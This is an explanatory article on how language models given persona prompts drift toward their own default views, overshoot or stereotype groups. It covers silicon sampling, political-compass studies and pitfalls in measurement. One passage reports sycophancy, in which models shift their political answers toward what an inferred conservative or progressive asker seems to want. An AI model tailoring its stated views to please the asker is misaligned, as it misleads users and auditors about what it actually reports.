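# How Language Models Given Personas Shift Toward Their Own Default Views

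## Persona prompts and a model's default views

A persona prompt tells a language model to answer as a described person, a member of a group or a fictional character. Researchers use these prompts to have models stand in for survey respondents, voters, customers and participants in group discussions. The model's answers often lean toward those it gives without a persona.

*Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) describes three-way debates on climate change between agents that all ran on GPT-3.5. One agent had a Republican's backstory, another had a Democrat's, and the third was told only "You are an American". Each agent rated the severity of climate change from 0 to 10 before the debate and after every round. The Republican agents' ratings started low and rose over a few turns toward the rating of the agent with no politics in its prompt,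 which hardly changed. This happened even though the Republican backstory stayed in the prompt throughout. Ratings drifted similarly when Republican agents debated only each other, so persuasion by opponents cannot be the whole explanation.

### What a persona prompt changes in a model

A language model starts as a base model, which developers train on a very large body of text by many authors to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. A sentence that begins "As a lifelong hunter, I think gun laws" tends to continue differently from one that begins "As an emergency-room nurse, I think gun laws", so a model that infers who is writing can predict the rest more accurately. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, and presents as a hypothesis the idea that prediction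 teaches models to simulate such speakers.

Post-training is the later training that turns the base model into a helpful assistant. Developers show it examples of good replies and reward the replies that raters prefer, until one assistant voice dominates. Marks and colleagues call their account of this the Persona Selection Model. As *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises it, a model learns to simulate many characters before post-training, which then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. (Other researchers have looked for this voice inside the network and describe an "Assistant Axis" in its internal activity.)

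The evidence for the account is mixed. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports it by showing that internal directions for character traits, taken from early base checkpoints, still steer the same traits in the finished assistant. The experiments in *Story Imprinting* fit the account less well. Training a model on stories about human characters gave the Assistant some of those characters' quirks, such as mentioning crows after an unrelated trigger, and it is unlikely that any coherent persona in the original training text had that habit.

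A persona prompt adds words to the context but doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The model computes p(answer | persona, question) instead of p(answer | question), using the same weights. The tendencies it learned in post-training are therefore still in those weights when the Republican agent takes its turn.

Post-training can strengthen or weaken the effect of persona prompts. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one attribute of a persona at a time, such as its stated tolerance for risk, and measured how much the odds between two answers changed. They compared these effects before and after post-training in seven pairs of small open models. The average effect after training ranged from 0.76 to 4.96 times its size in the base model. In one model, OLMo-3, the first stage of post-training strengthened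 the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but the effect of gender shrank in all three kinds of task. In a separate comparison with human surveys, the trained version always responded more strongly than the base model but could fit people's answers less well. Recalibrating the model's confidence removed most of this loss of fit but left errors in how it ordered the groups.

### Default, target and the errors between them

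Suppose a survey asks Republicans of a certain age and region to rate how serious climate change is, out of 10. Their answers range from 0 to 10 and average 4. The *target* is the answer the persona should give, here the survey average of 4. If there is no survey, the target is the view the researcher wrote into the prompt. The *default* is the model's answer to the same question without a persona, say 8.

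If the Republican persona answers 6, the error is a *shift toward the default*, meaning that the answer lies between the target and the default or reaches the default. If the persona answers 1, the error is an *overshoot*, because the target lies between the answer and the default. "Overshoot" also describes an agent that changes its answer more than people do after new information. *Stereotyping* means giving the answer that the model associates with a group instead of the range of answers its members give, as when every Republican persona answers 2. *Persona collapse* means that many different personas give few distinct answers, as when a rancher, a nurse and a retired teacher, each with a page of biography, all answer 5 for the same reason.

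*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open models' ratings of short texts with those of human annotators whose demographics were known. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated online comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did. Telling the post-trained models to answer as a Black annotator raised their ratings by 0.080. If the models' default ratings matched the human average, this increase would overshoot the Black annotators' ratings.

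The results for gender look more like stereotyping. Women's offensiveness ratings were almost exactly the same as the average annotator's (+0.003), but giving the post-trained models a woman's profile raised their ratings by 0.039. For a single comment, the profile could have the opposite effect. Four women rated a comment about laws on what women may do with their bodies: two chose "not offensive at all", one chose the middle of the scale and one chose "very offensive". With a woman's profile, Llama 70B assigned 84% probability to "not offensive at all". Four raters are too few to establish what women think of that comment, but their ratings show a disagreement that the model's answer did not reflect.

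Sycophancy, which is agreement with the user, differs from all of these in whom the prompt describes. "You are a conservative Republican" describes the speaker that the model should imitate, while "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" describes the person asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested the second kind of prompt on six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using 500 survey questions on which the two US parties differ most. With no asker described, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of the questions. With a conservative asker, the share fell to 14–43%. In a debate, sycophancy can look like a return to the model's default views, because an agent that gives way may be doing either.

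### Silicon samples and what became of the early results

Researchers simulate respondents because real ones are slow and expensive to recruit. With plausible simulated answers, they can pilot a questionnaire, rehearse an experiment or fill a simulated town before paying anyone. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known method, silicon sampling, in *Out of One, Many*. They turned the demographic details of real participants in large US surveys into short backstories and had GPT-3 continue each one. They were looking for what they called algorithmic fidelity, which means that a model given the right backstory should reproduce the matching group's pattern of answers. The simulated vote shares were close to the real ones, but the fit was poor for political independents.

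That result prompted many further studies, and later work has shown that it depends on how the simulation is configured. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) re-examined the third of the original studies, which concerned how survey answers relate to one another (for instance, whether party is associated with church attendance in the simulated sample as it is among people). The correlation between the human and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 across configurations. A team that tried only one configuration could have reported a success or a failure in good faith, depending on which it chose. The same work tested choices of model, sampling settings, prompt format and demographic detail on two psychological scales, and found no combination that was best for every purpose.

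*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a successful method that PyMC Labs developed with Colgate-Palmolive, in which a model writes a free-text reaction to a product and software converts the text into a rating. Across 57 product surveys with 9,300 human responses, the method reproduced people's product rankings with about 90% of the reliability with which people reproduce their own. The same source reports weaker results for public opinion. In a European survey, adding a country label raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52, though results differed greatly between questions. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) used a newer model, GPT 5.4, to build samples with a fast method and a slow one, and both sets still diverged meaningfully from the human reference samples.

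Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, studied whose views a model's default views resemble. They gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel and compared each model's probabilities over the answer options with the answers of 60 US groups. Their score for one question is 1 − W/(N − 1), where N is the number of options and W is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, with work measured as the probability moved times the number of steps it moves. A score of 1 is a perfect match. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the US public as a whole than any of the models was.

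Base models' answers were closest to those of moderate people with lower incomes. The answers of OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closest to those of liberal, educated and well-paid people. Between the base model davinci and text-davinci-003, a later model trained on human feedback, the similarity score fell from 0.774 to 0.721 for liberals and from 0.772 to 0.661 for very conservative respondents. The later model therefore matched both groups less well, especially conservatives, rather than moving toward liberals. One reason is that it typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and no large group of people agrees that closely.

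Santurkar and colleagues then added demographic prompts for 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. They tried three phrasings and kept whichever worked best for each question, which favors the models. Most models improved a little for every group, by roughly the same amount, so the groups they had matched poorly still lagged behind. Those models are long obsolete, but Occhipinti and colleagues used the same kind of score on open models from recent families. Without a profile, these models matched White and college-educated annotators best. Adding a profile improved the match for 10 of 11 base models. It made almost no difference on average for the post-trained models, and it moved their answers further from those of Black annotators. The task was rating texts, so the result does not carry over directly to political opinion.

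### How the default varies

Researchers measure a model's default as a set of answers under particular conditions. Those answers change with the conditions, so the default is not necessarily the model's opinion.

Default political views differ between models. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected replies from five models that were current in the spring of 2026 to questions on 20 divisive US issues, and had 7,434 Americans rate them. The default replies of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama Maverick won more approval from the liberal side than from the conservative side, and those of Grok 4.1 did not. The lean varied by issue, and on a few issues most of the models' replies leaned conservative. Approval ratings measure how people receive a text, which is not quite the same as the position the text takes, but *PoliticsBench*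 (2026) found a similar ranking in role-play scenarios, where seven of eight models leaned left. Grok's average fell slightly to the right but was too variable to distinguish from neutral. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), which includes the newer GPT-5.6, found that most models favoured posts by Democratic politicians over posts by Republicans.

The political views a model expresses also depend on how it is asked. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a 75-question Swiss voting-advice questionnaire on policy, then asked nine of the leading ones to vote on 48 real Swiss referenda. Models that looked left of centre on the questionnaire came out centrist on the referenda. Two of them voted no on 83–94% of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones, which suggests caution about change more than ideology. Results differ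 again when models write freely. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) had six models write about 107 issues from the 2026 Swedish election and found that GPT's text was mostly neutral or ambivalent on 77 of them, whereas Grok's consistently supported the proposition on 50.

Small changes in wording can change a model's answer. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites work in which base models' survey answers varied so much with phrasing that they showed no clear political lean. A base model may therefore have no stable default view. Post-trained models are steadier. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) varied the set-up in 300 ways and found that the larger ones were mostly left-libertarian, but it does not call this a stable preference.

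The default may contain some sycophancy. Törnberg and Schimmel asked their models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. When no asker was described, 75% of the models' answers were the option that Democrats prefer, close to the 87% for a self-declared progressive. As Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge, a model's report about its own reasoning is weak evidence of what produced the answer. They also point out that the models furthest left at the start moved furthest right for a conservative asker. This pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because there were only six models and the measure of change includes the starting point. But the 28-to-62-point swing is large enough that an audit with a single prompt cannot establish a model's political position.

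A model's default views also vary with the language of the prompt. Barmettler found that Mistral's votes agreed across the Swiss national languages only 50% of the time, against 98% for GPT-5.4. On the same 62 political statements, *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) reports an average stance score of −1.10 in English, −2.49 in Portuguese and +1.18 in Amharic, where zero is neutral. The margins of error are wide, about one point either way for English. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that audits are run almost entirely in English, so most don't test for this variation. Testing whether a simulated Brazilian voter leans toward the default therefore requires measuring that default in Portuguese, on the same model, with the same question and answer options.

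## Measuring a shift toward the default

Researchers need three numbers to show that a persona answer has shifted toward the default: the model's answer without a persona (*d*), its answer with the persona (*p*) and the target (*t*). The Republican persona that answers 6 when real Republicans average 4 has shifted toward the default only because the model's default is 8. With a default of 1, the same error would be an overshoot, so readers can't tell which occurred if a study reports only *p* and *t*.

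One index combines the three numbers:

w = (p − t) / (d − t)

The index w gives the fraction of the distance from target to default that the persona answer has covered. It is 0 at the target, 1 at the default and above 1 beyond the default. A negative value means the answer overshot the target, away from the default. For the Republican persona, w = (6 − 4) / (8 − 4) = 0.5. None of the cited studies reports this index, and all values of w below are calculated here from published percentages.

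### A worked example with 640 Korean personas

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, report all three quantities for GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They mainly study group discussion between agents, but they surveyed the agents first. They took eight policy questions from two Korean national surveys, one on the environment (3,008 respondents) and one on the low birth rate (2,800). They drew the personas from Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a collection of synthetic citizens based on census data, using four profiles for each combination of sex, age band, education and region. Each profile included a free-text life story.

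Each persona chose between two plain statements, shown in random order without letter or number labels, and had no neutral option. The personas answered at temperature 0, where the model gives its most probable answer. To measure the default, Jang and colleagues removed the persona and asked each question 80 times at temperature 1, where the model samples from its probabilities. The percentages below are the shares of answers in favor of the position named first.

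| Question | No persona (d) | Full persona (p) | Public (t) | w | w, demographics only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work and family: flexible work over higher parental-leave pay | 100 | 100 | 61 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Economic support: tax benefits over cash | 0 | 11 | 56 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Environmental priority: environment over growth | 100 | 90 | 68 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Education and care: childcare services over a better curriculum | 100 | 79 | 58 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
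| Environmental means: penalties over voluntary efforts | 18 | 43 | 54 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Climate strategy: adaptation over energy transition | 1 | 97 | 70 | −0.39 | −0.28 |
| Climate technology: renewables over recycling | 100 | 12 | 51 | −0.80 | 0.51 |
| Housing: easier home loans over provisions for young families | 49 | 98 | 53 | – | – |

Answers to five of the eight questions were consistent with a shift toward the default. Adding personas did not change the model's answer on work and family. Almost every persona still preferred flexible work, while 39% of the public preferred the alternative. On environmental means, adding personas moved the answer most of the way from the model's default to the public's answer.

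The two climate questions are exceptions, because personas moved GPT-6 Sol's answers away from its default and past the public's. Without a persona, the model almost never put adaptation to floods and heat waves ahead of the energy transition. With personas it nearly always did, compared with 70% of the public. On climate technology, its support for renewables fell from 100% without a persona to 12% with personas, compared with 51% among the public. Anyone who assumed that all persona errors lean toward the default would have misread both results.

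On housing, the default and the target are so close that the index w is meaningless. The formula gives about −11, but with 80 samples the default of 49% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so even the sign is unknown. The personas still produced a large error, widening the gap from the public from 4 points to 45. This is why w should be reported with the raw gap. Averaged over all eight questions, the gap from the public fell only from 41 points without a persona to 31 with one. Excluding housing, it fell from 46 to 29.

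### What the persona description contributes

Jang and colleagues also tried shorter descriptions. The prompt "You are a South Korean citizen" left the average gap at 39 points, and on most questions the answers stayed within two points of the default. Adding sex, age, education and region cut the gap to 30. With the full profile, including the life story, the gap was 31, so the demographic attributes account for nearly all of the improvement.

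The life stories still changed individual answers a great deal. With demographics alone, 76% of personas chose renewables on the climate-technology question, which gives w = 0.51, a shift toward the default. With the full profile, the share fell to 12% and the error became an overshoot. This 64-point difference is large enough to be meaningful, although small differences between the two sets mean little because the demographics-only personas answered at temperature 0.7.

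Details in a persona can affect unrelated choices. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) switched a simulated user's appetite for risk between high and low, then asked whether the user would take a vivid orange phone case or a muted grey one. The choice of color changed with the appetite for risk. Across 477 simulated settings and five open models, they counted how often the probabilities of an unrelated choice moved by more than 15 points. This happened in 38–76% of settings when the prompt said that the user had no preference on the unrelated matter, but in at most 3.6% when it stated a preference. Such spillover could explain the climate-technology answers, but Jang and colleagues added each life story as a whole, so their comparison can't isolate a cause.

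Other surveys also suggest that a persona description helps unevenly. Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, compared two open models with US respondents to the World Values Survey on more than 70,000 individual answers. Personas did not clearly improve accuracy overall. Accuracy hardly changed on most questions, but it fell sharply on a few questions and for some underrepresented groups. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation: an attribute can only help if it correlates with the answer among real people. Age and region may be only weakly related to whether a Korean prefers tax benefits to cash.

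### Differences between groups

A simulated population should also reproduce which groups favor a position more than others. Jang and colleagues made 110 comparisons between pairs of groups. The personas matched the direction of the human difference in 49, reversed it in 51 and tied in 10. Many of the human differences are small enough to be noise, but among the 39 that exceeded 5 points, the personas still matched only 14 and reversed 19.

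A uniform shift toward the default cannot produce these reversals. Rearranging the index gives p = (1 − w)t + wd. If every group shifted by the same fraction w, and w was less than 1, the differences between groups would shrink to (1 − w) times their original size but keep their direction. To reverse them, the model has to treat the groups differently.

On the question about environmental priority, the average w of 0.69 hides a large difference between education levels. In the human survey, 87% of people with at most a middle-school education put the environment before growth, compared with 68% of those with graduate degrees. Among the personas, the figures were 86% and 98%. The least educated personas matched the human figure almost exactly (w = −0.08), while the graduate personas were nearly at the default (w = 0.94). Stereotyping is a plausible explanation, since a model that associates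 environmentalism with education would make the same mistake, but the survey data alone can't confirm it.

### Other models and question formats

The average error persisted when Jang and colleagues ran the same survey on five more models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1. The six models' answers differed from the public's by an average of 23 to 31 points, and none matched more than 51 of the 110 group directions. A set of 256 American personas answering in English did no better. At least 97% of them chose the same side on four of five questions, and their answers differed from Pew Research Center surveys by an average of 33 points.

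The index w can also be calculated for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-6 Luna on three questions, because Jang and colleagues report the models' answers without a persona. On climate technology, w is 0.34 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.35 for GPT-6 Luna, compared with −0.80 for GPT-6 Sol. On housing, it is 0.57 for GPT-4.1-mini and 1.00 for GPT-6 Luna. On education and care, it is 0.87 for GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-4.1-mini's default is too close to the public's view to give a useful figure. Most of these values fit a shift toward the default, and GPT-6 Sol's overshoot on climate technology looks peculiar to that model with one kind of prompt.

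It may also depend on the question format. The human respondents had picked their first and second choices from lists of five to nine options, so Jang and colleagues gave the GPT-6 Sol personas the original questionnaire too. On the seven comparable questions, the average gap was 31 points, close to the 29 points with two statements, but individual answers changed a lot. Support for renewables on climate technology went from 12% to 94%, and support for adaptation on climate strategy went from 97% to 50%. If the default stayed the same, w would become 0.88 for climate technology and 0.29 for climate strategy, so neither would still be an overshoot. For environmental means, w would fall from 0.31 to −0.47. These values are hypothetical because Jang and colleagues didn't measure the default in this format, but they are a reason to trust the finding of a large average error more than the label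 on any one question.

Housing was an extreme case. In the original format, only 2.7% of personas put either of the two benchmark options among their top two choices. Dedicated housing supply was chosen by 98.8% of personas, compared with 33.7% of people.

### Forced choices and refusals

A model's measured default can depend heavily on whether it has to choose an answer. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. Of 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models, 10 used prompts meant to force an answer. When Röttger and colleagues removed that pressure, all ten models they tested often failed to pick an option, and four never picked one. In a sample of these replies, 63% argued both sides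 and 6% refused outright. A default measured under forced choice therefore shows which side a model picks when it can't stay neutral, even if it would give a neutral answer without that constraint, as many models would.

Refusals can create an apparent shift toward the default if researchers drop them. Suppose a conservative persona answers the questions where it agrees with the assistant's usual views and declines some of the others. The remaining answers will lie closer to the default even though no answer has changed. In Jang and colleagues' survey, adding a neutral option and excluding the neutral answers left the average gap at 32 points, so this problem probably doesn't explain their main result.

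Models' answers change again when they write free text. Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts about the same propositions, and told them to take a clear stance. On about a third of the propositions, the models mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in free text. No proposition changed in the other direction. Researchers who took *d* from a questionnaire and *p* from a debate transcript could mistake this effect of format for a change of view.

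The wording of the question also affects the results. When Röttger and colleagues varied only the opening question ("What is your opinion on…", "What is your view on…"), GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions. They concluded that researchers should make claims about a model in a particular setting and avoid global claims about its values. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test on the grounds that models lean the same way across different questionnaires, and that open-ended answers are impractical for experiments with millions of responses. The two positions are compatible. Both models in the paraphrase experiment stayed in the test's libertarian-left quarter under every wording, but their distance from the center varied widely. The results are therefore consistent enough to tell which side a default is on, but not to estimate w, which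 depends on the distance.

The same problem affects *p*. According to *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026), personas' survey answers vary systematically between prompts that mean the same thing. Averaging *d* and *p* over several wordings reduces the risk that the difference between them comes from one particular wording.

### Option order and rating scales

Some models respond more to the position or label of an option than to its content. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models and found that all of them substantially favored or avoided the label "A". When they averaged over different option orders, the base models' answers were spread almost evenly across the options, as if chosen at random. The post-trained models' answers varied more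 from question to question. GPT-4's answers were the closest to people's, but they were closer to the census responses than to random choice on only 6 of the 25 questions.

This casts doubt on part of the early evidence about whose views models share. A model that answers almost at random will look most similar to whichever group is most evenly divided. In the surveys Santurkar and colleagues used, the most evenly divided groups were the low-income and moderate ones, which their base models had seemed to match best. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the apparent move toward liberal, educated and wealthy groups after training on human feedback could be a similar artefact.

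Position bias can also look like a shift toward the default. If a model always picks the first option, *d* and *p* are both 100% when the order is fixed and both about 50% when it is random. Either way, *w* is 1, whatever the target. Randomizing the order stops the bias from favoring one side, but it can't distinguish a persona that holds the model's default view from a model that ignores the question. Researchers can tell these apart by asking each question in both orders and counting how often the model picks the same statement.

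Jang and colleagues randomized the order of the options, and six of their eight defaults lay within one point of 0% or 100%. A model that chose by position could not have produced those figures. Housing was the exception, with a default of 49% without a persona and 50% for the "South Korean citizen". GPT-6 Sol may have been divided on housing, or it may have been choosing by position.

Newer models and methods have not removed the problem. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 chose the same answer position up to 91.67% of the time. It describes the size of the bias as well established but its direction as disputed. For hosted models that return only text, it recommends permuting the options as the only remedy. With a small open model, *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the answer scale moved average persona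 answers by about 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale. It attributes this shift to the underlying model rather than the persona prompt.

Rating scales and yes/no questions have their own biases. Jang and colleagues had personas rate each of two opposing positions from 0 to 2. On seven of the eight questions, more than 99% of personas gave both positions at least a 1, and the average gap from the public rose to 36 points. For yes/no questions, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly toward "yes" and others toward "no", so no single correction would work for all of them.

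The method used to extract answers also affects the results. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods, using 32 million simulated answers from ten open models to four political surveys. The early studies commonly read the probabilities the model assigned to its first token. With models of 32 to 70 billion parameters, answers obtained this way agreed poorly when the order or labels of the options changed, scoring 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Restricting the output to the valid options raised the score to 0.74. Having the model write out a probability for every option worked well for reproducing the spread of answers within a group. Letting the model reason first did not reliably help. Software such as *QSTN* (2025) now automates many of these checks, including reversed orders, different labels and questionnaires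 without a "don't know" option.

### Temperature

At temperature 0, a small preference can look unanimous. Suppose a model without a persona puts 95% of its probability on an option, the persona prompt lowers this to 60%, and half of the real group choose that option. Sampling at temperature 1 gives d = 95 and p = 60, so w = 0.22. At temperature 0, the model picks the option every time with or without the persona, so d and p are both 100 and w = 1.

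In Jang and colleagues' main survey, the personas answered at temperature 0 and the model without a persona answered at temperature 1. This difference hardly matters for the six near-unanimous defaults. On environmental means, the default of 18% might have been 0% at temperature 0, which would lower w from 0.31 to 0.20. When they repeated the persona survey at temperature 1, the average gap between the personas and the public was again 31 points, so temperature 0 did not cause it.

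Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee that a model will give the same answer each time. When Jang and colleagues asked the same agents the same questions again, between 5% and 30% of the answers changed, depending on the model. Many of these changes cancel out in a survey of 640 personas, but in a study that follows a single persona before and after an event, a changed answer may be due only to this variation.

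### Choosing the target

If the target is wrong, the measure can show a shift even when the persona's answer is correct. In the Republican example, the real average is 4 and the default is 8. A researcher without survey data might assume that a Republican would answer 1. If the persona answers 4, matching the real average, the assumed target gives w = (4 − 1) / (8 − 1) = 0.43.

Such assumptions often contain some truth, which makes them hard to notice. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) gives the example of the belief that Republicans are wealthy. More than half of the richest 1% of Americans were Republicans in a 2011 Gallup report, but that is little evidence that the typical Republican is wealthy. To find exaggerations of this kind, the study compares models' predictions of what partisans think with the answers of people who identify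 as Democrats or Republicans. A target needs the same comparison with real people's answers before researchers measure a persona against it.

Even with real survey data, researchers must choose whether to compare a persona's answers with one person's answers or with the average for similar people. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 personas from individual respondents to the European Social Survey. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers correlated at 0.59 with the estimated average for people with the same profile, but at only 0.28 with the answers of the person each persona described. The respondents' own answers correlated at 0.44 with that average, because people with the same profile disagree. A persona's answers will therefore often differ from a single respondent's for reasons unrelated to the model's default.

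The same experiment found that the models exaggerated the differences between personas, an error that w can miss completely. The profile accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in people's. If the differences are too large in both directions, the personas' average can still match the public's, and w is then 0.

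## Political and social personas in single answers

The simplest test of a persona prompt gives the model one persona and one question, with no other conversation. Other speakers can't influence the answer, so any error comes from the model, the persona description or the wording of the question. The largest tests of this kind use the Political Compass Test, which places each respondent on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian) based on their responses to 62 propositions. Both axes run from −10 to 10.

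### Where 200,000 personas fall on the political compass

Bernardelle, Fröhling and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, gave the test to four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Mistral, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Zephyr. Each model answered every proposition as each of 200,000 personas from PersonaHub, a public collection of short synthetic descriptions, for a total of 12.4 million answers per model. In all four models, most personas fell in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass, though Zephyr's were closer to the center. A small minority in every model fell in the right-authoritarian quarter.

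The same team's follow-up, *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, repeated the test and added three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters. Most personas again fell in the left-libertarian quarter, but the personas spread more widely in the larger models, covering 37–49% of the compass compared with 14–35% in the smaller ones. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the share rose from 14% to 37%. Some of Llama 3.1 70B's personas fell far from the main cluster and together covered half of the right-authoritarian quarter.

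The clustering may be a shift toward the default, since many models lean the same way without a persona, but the evidence is incomplete. The index w requires a target position for each persona, and nobody knows where a Sri Lankan athletics coach or a French documentary maker belongs on the compass. PersonaHub doesn't represent any real population, and because language models wrote its descriptions, the characters may already lean left as written. Bernardelle and colleagues also found that the clusters didn't coincide with the models' defaults, and that the four distributions resembled one another more than they matched those defaults. If each model had shifted its personas toward its own default, they should have clustered there.

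The pattern is not peculiar to PersonaHub. The follow-up found similar clustering with 20,000 personas from Nemotron-Personas-USA, though these are also synthetic.

The content of a description affected the answers even without an added political label. The follow-up sorted the personas into 15 themes and compared each theme with the model's overall distribution. Personas connected with history fell further left, those connected with business fell further right, and those connected with politics were unusually common at both extremes. The differences were concentrated in a few propositions, mostly economic, such as whether land should be bought and sold. A model could have learned these associations from real differences between professions or from stereotypes about them, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. Some descriptions also state a political view outright, such as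 one of a socialist historian from Oxford.

### Adding a political label

Both studies then added a political label to every description and repeated the test. In the follow-up, "a retired Olympic athlete" became "a right leaning authoritarian retired Olympic athlete". The table shows how far the average position moved, with the economic shift first and the social second. Positive numbers mean a move to the right or toward authoritarianism. The 2024 columns come from Bernardelle and colleagues and the 2025 columns from *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*.

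| Model | Right-authoritarian label, 2024 | Right-authoritarian label, 2025 | Left-libertarian label, 2024 | Left-libertarian label, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +1.18 / +2.26 | +1.42 / +2.66 | −2.18 / −1.57 | +0.68 / −1.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.19 / +3.20 | +4.52 / +3.71 | +0.16 / +0.68 | −0.74 / −0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +2.29 / +2.44 | +1.59 / +1.36 | −0.15 / +0.47 | +2.83 / −0.40 |
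| Zephyr 7B | +1.60 / +1.13 | +1.82 / +1.83 | −1.99 / −1.27 | +1.12 / −1.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | – | +4.67 / +7.18 | – | −1.02 / −1.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | – | +5.20 / +6.87 | – | −0.90 / −1.89 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | – | +5.55 / +6.88 | – | −1.77 / −2.35 |

The right-authoritarian label moved every model in the intended direction on both axes. The large models moved about 5 points on the economic axis and 7 on the social axis. A default that held persona answers firmly in place should have prevented this movement. The left-libertarian label usually had a smaller effect. Bernardelle and colleagues suggest this may be because the training data contains more left-libertarian material, and they also point out that the models already leaned left-libertarian.

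The difference between the two labels is less consistent than this summary implies. In the 2024 results, Mistral and Zephyr moved further left under the left-libertarian label than they moved right under the other. The asymmetry on the economic axis came from Llama and Qwen, which hardly moved on that axis under the left-libertarian label and moved slightly toward authoritarianism on the social axis.

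The follow-up cleaned up the persona descriptions, added the word "leaning" to the labels and restricted the output to the four valid answers. The economic shift under the left-libertarian label then changed direction in all four small models. Mistral's, for example, went from −2.18 to +0.68. Neither study isolates the cause, but a result that changes sign after adjustments like these is weak evidence about the models' political commitments. The right-authoritarian shifts kept their direction in every case.

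Rewording the instructions also helps show which shifts to trust. When the follow-up reworded the task without any political label, Mistral's average position moved by 1.51 points on the social axis, more than the 1.25 points it moved under the left-libertarian label. Rewording moved Llama 3.1 70B's average by about half a point on each axis, far less than its right-authoritarian shifts of 4.67 and 7.18. Significance tests don't help here, because with 200,000 matched personas even Llama's shift of 0.16 points is statistically significant.

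### Shift size and room to move

A model that is already near one corner of the compass can't move much further toward it. If Llama 3.1 70B's personas averaged −5 on the social axis before anyone added a label, they could move 5 points toward the libertarian end and 15 toward the authoritarian end. The observed shifts of −1.90 and +7.18 differ nearly fourfold in points, but they would cover 38% and 48% of the available distance. With a starting average of −6, the figures would be 48% and 45%, and the left-libertarian label would have had the larger proportional effect. These starting positions are hypothetical, but they show why the size of a shift can't measure resistance.

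A small shift may also be correct. If a persona already answers as a left-libertarian would, adding that label should not change its answers. Showing that the personas shifted too little would require comparing them with real people who describe themselves as left-libertarian, and neither study has survey data on such people.

The spread of the personas fits the idea that they had limited room to move on the scale. In the follow-up, Llama 3.1 70B's personas were on average 1.45 points from the center of their distribution. This distance fell to 0.74 under the left-libertarian label and rose to 2.28 under the right-authoritarian label. The personas could have bunched together under the left-libertarian label because they were pressed against the edge of the scale, or because of stereotyping, if they had all adopted the same picture of a left-libertarian.

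Qwen 2.5 7B moved 2.83 points to the right when given the label "left leaning libertarian", further than the 1.59 points it moved under the right-authoritarian label. All three large models moved left as instructed. Limited room can't explain Qwen's movement in the wrong direction. Possibly, because "libertarian" usually implies support for free markets in American usage, a small model may give that word more weight than "left leaning". Bernardelle and colleagues warn that models may understand these labels differently from how the test defines them.

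### Views that are unusual for a group

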